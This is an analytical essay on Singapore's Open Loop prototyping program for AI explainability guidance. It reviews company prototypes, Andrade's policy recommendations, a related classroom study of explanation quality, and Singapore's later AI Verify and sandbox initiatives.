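**Evercomm** designed two features for companies that manage equipment such as chillers and pumps. The first shows different teams different information in the same interface. Staff writing a sustainability report see environmental indicators, for example, while another team checks how the machines are running. The second detects faults and recommends action, which an equipment manager can accept or reject, and the manager's response helps retrain the model. In Andrade's account, neither feature tells the manager why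 the system suspects a fault. The manager can inspect the chiller, but would have a better basis for rejecting an alert if it showed the unusual temperature or pressure reading that triggered it.

**Halosis** explained its AI to people who sell through social media by calling it a "virtual assistant" and marking it with a robot icon. Sellers can let it answer customers and process orders automatically, or do that work themselves. They can also leave an AI feature off until they are ready to share the data it needs. Sellers therefore learn what the assistant does and can refuse it, but they don't learn how it chooses a reply or how often it gets an order wrong. Andrade calls this simple without being oversimplified, but it is closer to a product description than an explanation, because the screen he describes gives the advantages of using AI and none of the risks.

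**Trabble** designed an explanation for hotel guests who check in on their own devices and upload an image of their passport. If the image is too poor for a reliable result, the system warns the guest and describes the conditions it needs. The design is modest, but it explains a likely cause of failure when the guest can fix it. It wouldn't help a guest whose clear image failed anyway. However, Andrade lists Trabble's chosen application as language software, so the company seems to have designed this explanation for a different feature.

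**Nodeflux** demonstrated a face recognition feature that gives customers reasons for false matches and other unexpected results. It also added a disclaimer about the limits of AI. Errors are a good place to start, since false matches can do serious harm. But Andrade doesn't show what the reasons look like, and somebody has to notice that a match is false before asking for them. The explanation also goes to Nodeflux's customer, and the misidentified person may never hear about it.

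Bukalapak proposed layered explanations that start at the simplest level and let people ask for more. Deloitte similarly suggested letting recipients choose the level of complexity. This could satisfy both the participants who wanted an explanation that a five-year-old would understand and those who feared oversimplifying. But the company would still have to decide what goes into each layer. For a scam score, the deeper layers would also be the most useful to scammers, so Bukalapak would have to limit the detail it gives and send honest sellers who want to know more to a human reviewer.

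## The five recommendations and what followed

Andrade addresses his five recommendations to policymakers deciding how to regulate AI explanations. He asks them to help companies estimate costs and benefits, tailor guidance to its readers, link it to practical tools, develop it jointly with companies, and test it more often. He bases them mostly on what participants told him and on some published research. Participants' requests are good evidence of where the guidance falls short, but weaker evidence of what would fix it.

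### Estimating costs and benefits

Participants generally thought explanations were worth having but didn't know what they would cost. One told Andrade that the value was clear but the effort and cost were "unclear and uncertain". Andrade therefore wants policymakers to work with companies on ways of estimating both, and to publish the methods with worked examples. He suggests using 2014 guidance on compliance costs from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, as a model. The guidance breaks costs down into items such as labor, overheads, equipment and outside services.

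Companies must update their explanations when they change their models, so the costs continue after launch. Andrade warns that this may put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Citing earlier research, he adds that companies may choose worse models because they are easier to explain. This concern depends on a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin disputes.

Andrade gives no cost estimates of his own. The organizers were already sending participants questions through an app, so they could easily have asked each company to log its hours. Even 12 rough figures would have helped other companies judge whether to expect days or months of work.

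Benefits are harder to estimate. Suppose Bukalapak spends 60 working days building an explanation for its scam score and 20 days a year maintaining it. If sellers then send 1,000 fewer complaints a year, and each complaint takes half an hour to handle, the company saves 500 hours a year, or about 62 working days. In the second year, the total time saved exceeds the time spent building and maintaining the explanation. But this calculation leaves out the benefit to honest sellers who get their listings back sooner, because the company doesn't receive it. Andrade counts better redress for users as a benefit, but most of the benefits he lists are commercial, such as revenue and brand recognition. A method based on the company's return would undervalue explanations where people have the most to lose.

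### Guidance for particular readers, with tools attached

Participants complained that much of the text didn't concern them. Andrade recommends that each framework include a section showing which provisions are for whom, and at what stage of building a product. For instance, data scientists might be directed to the passages on documenting how a model was trained, and product managers to those on answering customers. He also recommends adapting guidance to fields such as pharmaceuticals, employment and content moderation. The program supports sorting guidance by role, since people in many different jobs took part. It provides less evidence for adapting guidance by sector, because no drug company or recruiter was involved.

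Participants also wanted benchmarks and more practical instructions, so Andrade recommends toolkits, certificates and training. Policymakers could point to existing ones, adapt them, or create new ones to fill gaps. He mentions a certificate in AI ethics and governance from Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore Computer Society, which has a module on explainability. This recommendation most directly addresses the problem that Singapore's guidance is hard to act on. But the organizers never asked participants about the program's own technical guide, so Andrade can't say what kind of tool helps.

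### Working with companies and running more tests

Some participants felt that policymakers don't understand technology or how policy affects business. Andrade suggests that officials and companies meet in regular forums to learn from each other, and work together on policy through crowdsourcing, citizen participation and similar methods. Governments could then share the results as case studies, dashboards or podcasts.

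He observes that companies "have a vested interest in contributing to policy making" and treats this as a reason to involve them. It is also a reason to be careful, since a company may prefer whatever rule costs it least. Citizen participation could provide a counterweight. It could also add knowledge that neither Bukalapak nor IMDA has, such as what a seller who has lost her listings knows about a scam score. The program didn't try it.

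Finally, Andrade urges governments to run more prototyping programs, which are Meta's own method, and more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products or practices under a regulator's supervision. His main evidence is that the "vast majority" of participants thought testing policy ideas was worthwhile, but these were people who had agreed to spend months doing it.

He also wants governments to assess the impact of such experiments more consistently and to involve more people from universities and civil society. The call for impact assessment is the more valuable of the two. IMDA could, for example, revise its guidance, give the old and new versions to two fresh groups of companies, and have customers judge the resulting explanations.

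### Does more specific guidance help?

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran a similar comparison, but without customers. They studied 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had worked, interned or done research in one of those fields. The students had to explain a hypothetical device that checks eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each wrote general information about the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis. The task took about eight hours.

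In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 124 students into six groups. Half the groups received a one-sentence policy that asked for plain-language documentation, notice that an automated system was in use, the name of the organization responsible, and clear explanations of outcomes. The other half also received a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, naming the personal data it used and writing at an eighth-grade reading level. Some policies said their purpose was to help people work with AI, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and some stated no purpose.

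Neither the extra detail nor the purpose made much difference. Students seem to have written what came naturally to them. They usually reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy required it, and they rarely named the responsible organization, even though every version of the policy required that.

In the second experiment, 70 students from another semester all received the detailed list, and this time their grades depended on following it. They also had to write one document for nurses or volunteers and one for patients. Compliance rose on most requirements but often remained low. Only 20% reported what personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

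The explanations remained poor. The researchers judged that 88% would probably be incomprehensible to anyone without machine learning expertise. Nearly half of the explanations of individual diagnoses highlighted parts of the eye image with no description of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four explanations of individual diagnoses met the reading-level requirement. Enforcement did help in one respect, as more students considered how people would use the device, particularly in the general information.

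A few students did much better. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight, and advised them to see an eye specialist urgently.

These results count against the idea that a longer list of requirements will improve explanations. They count less against the Open Loop participants' request for instructions on how to do the work, because the detailed policy told students what to include but not how to find out what a patient needs to know. Nahar and colleagues still recommend training and more concrete guidance, including suggestions to interview users and test explanations on them, but they didn't test that combination. The students had already had 160 minutes of lectures and an 80-minute lab on explainability, mostly about technical tools, so a certificate that teaches LIME and SHAP probably wouldn't be enough.

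In the first experiment, students assessed their own compliance and often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. This raises a concern about ISAGO, which relies on self-assessment.

The study has limits. The students were doing homework rather than developing a product, and they had no access to nurses or patients. The second experiment used a different class and also named the audience, so enforcement may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, so, like Open Loop, they never found out what the intended readers would have understood.

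### The companion project on interface design

TTC Labs took a more visual approach to the same guidance in a project whose report came out in May 2022. The project aimed to turn principles of transparency into a framework for what users see and control on screen. According to X0PA AI's *X0PA Partners with Meta, TTC Labs and IMDA* (2022), five startups from Asia-Pacific and Europe took part. X0PA sells software that screens job candidates and helps select them, so its product could do more harm to people than most products in the Open Loop program.

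At Design Jam workshops, the startups built prototypes of the user experience, according to Good Design's award entry *People-Centric Approaches to AI Explainability* (2023). The organizers documented the prototypes and drew general design principles from them. For example, a hypothetical hiring company might start from the principle that people should know when AI affects them. A designer could turn this into a notice beside the "apply" button, a short list of the qualifications the software looks for, and a link for requesting human review. If similar screens worked for a lender and a marketplace, the pattern could go into guidance for others to copy.

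Yeong Zee Kin, then IMDA's assistant chief executive for data protection and innovation, singled out this idea in his foreword to Andrade's report. He wanted policy guidance to include typical designs that turn its principles into something users can see and use. Such designs would give companies a more practical starting point than advice to "consider" a practice, but a company could copy one without checking that its own users understand it.

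The award entry says that policymakers have used the project's frameworks and that IMDA continues to promote the report. The entry gives no example of a policy that changed as a result.

### What Singapore did next

In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems. According to *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022), the explainability checks include a technical test that identifies the factors contributing to a model's output, and the company provides evidence of what it considered when choosing the model. For transparency, the company shows that it gives people who may be affected suitable information about the system's intended use, limitations and risks.

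This partly provides the yardsticks that participants wanted. Asking companies to explain their choice of model is also useful, because it prompts them to consider whether they need a black box. But AI Verify checks companies' claims about their systems and doesn't set ethical standards. It can show Bukalapak which features raise a seller's scam score, but not whether the seller would understand an explanation based on them.

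There is little evidence that Open Loop contributed to any of this. Yeong's foreword to the July 2022 report already mentions the launch of AI Verify, so the published recommendations came too late to shape its first version. IMDA staff could have applied lessons from the program earlier, since it ended in March 2021. Andrade says only that the program helped inform IMDA's ongoing work on AI governance. IMDA lists his report and the one from TTC Labs as sources of lessons for businesses, but doesn't connect either to a later framework. In IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*, Meta praises the AI Verify toolkit and X0PA describes working on it, but neither mentions Open Loop.

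AI Singapore told Andrade's team that it was developing its own audit framework, with software tools and standardized tests. IMDA could therefore easily have arrived at the idea of a testing toolkit without Open Loop.

Singapore's later work has focused on newer kinds of AI. In 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which supports the toolkit, published a governance framework for generative AI that IMDA says expands on the 2020 Model Framework. In February 2025 they launched a pilot that, according to IMDA, paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organizations using generative AI. The organizations came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, two important sectors missing from Open Loop's group. One finding was that risks often depend on context, and Open Loop's participants had said much the same about explanations.

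IMDA and the foundation then turned the pilot into a sandbox and extended it to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, reports that sector regulators can also use the sandbox to get feedback on their own AI guidelines. Andrade recommended something similar, but again there is no evidence that he prompted it. In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on safely deploying OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority published case study on safe deployment of OpenClaw* (2026).

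Meanwhile, basic questions about explanations remained open. AI Singapore's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026) reports on a roundtable, though 2026 is the date of a rebranded copy and the discussion may be older. AI Singapore defines transparency as general openness about a whole system, including notice that AI is in use, and explainability as the reasoning behind the system's outcomes. It acknowledges that some people consider explainability part of transparency, as PDPC did in the Model Framework. Under AI Singapore's definitions, the robot icon that Halosis designed provides transparency but not explainability.

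AI Singapore also believes that work on what to explain, to whom, when and why is at an early stage. Open Loop asked each company to make largely the same choices in its scenario chart.

### Open Loop after Singapore

Open Loop ran a second program on explainability in Mexico from February to August 2021. It worked with the Inter-American Development Bank and C Minds, a Mexican organization, and Mexico's transparency and data protection authority supported the program. According to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2023), ten companies tested a governance framework and a playbook for applying it. Andrade points to Mexico for feedback on implementation guides.

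He expected the Mexican report in 2022, but it appeared in August 2023. Its recommendations are similar to what he heard in Singapore. Explanations should be concise and easy to understand, fit into the product through notifications and visual aids, and have benefits that outweigh their costs. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but less persuasive than the same result from an independent group, because both programs used Meta's method.

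Open Loop has since run programs on other subjects, often with larger groups. Its program on the EU's AI Act involved more than 50 companies. Open Loop's *Program Overview* also lists a test of US guidance on managing AI risks, which began in late 2023, and a British program on competition between AI models, which began in September 2024.

Between June and September 2025, Open Loop held workshops in six European cities where more than 120 experts discussed how to simplify EU digital law. Participants described problems and proposed reforms instead of applying a text to their own products, so the exercise was less like a test. Open Loop (2025) concluded that the EU should abandon what it calls a "zero-risk" approach to enforcement. The laws discussed also apply to Meta, which makes this work closer to lobbying than the Singapore program was.

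A program that began in India in July 2025 keeps more of the original method. Open Loop asks over 50 companies how they can anonymize personal data under India's data protection law, particularly when they use generative AI. It planned to combine interviews and similar research with quantitative methods, which could supply the kind of counts missing from Andrade's report. The results were planned for publication in early 2026.
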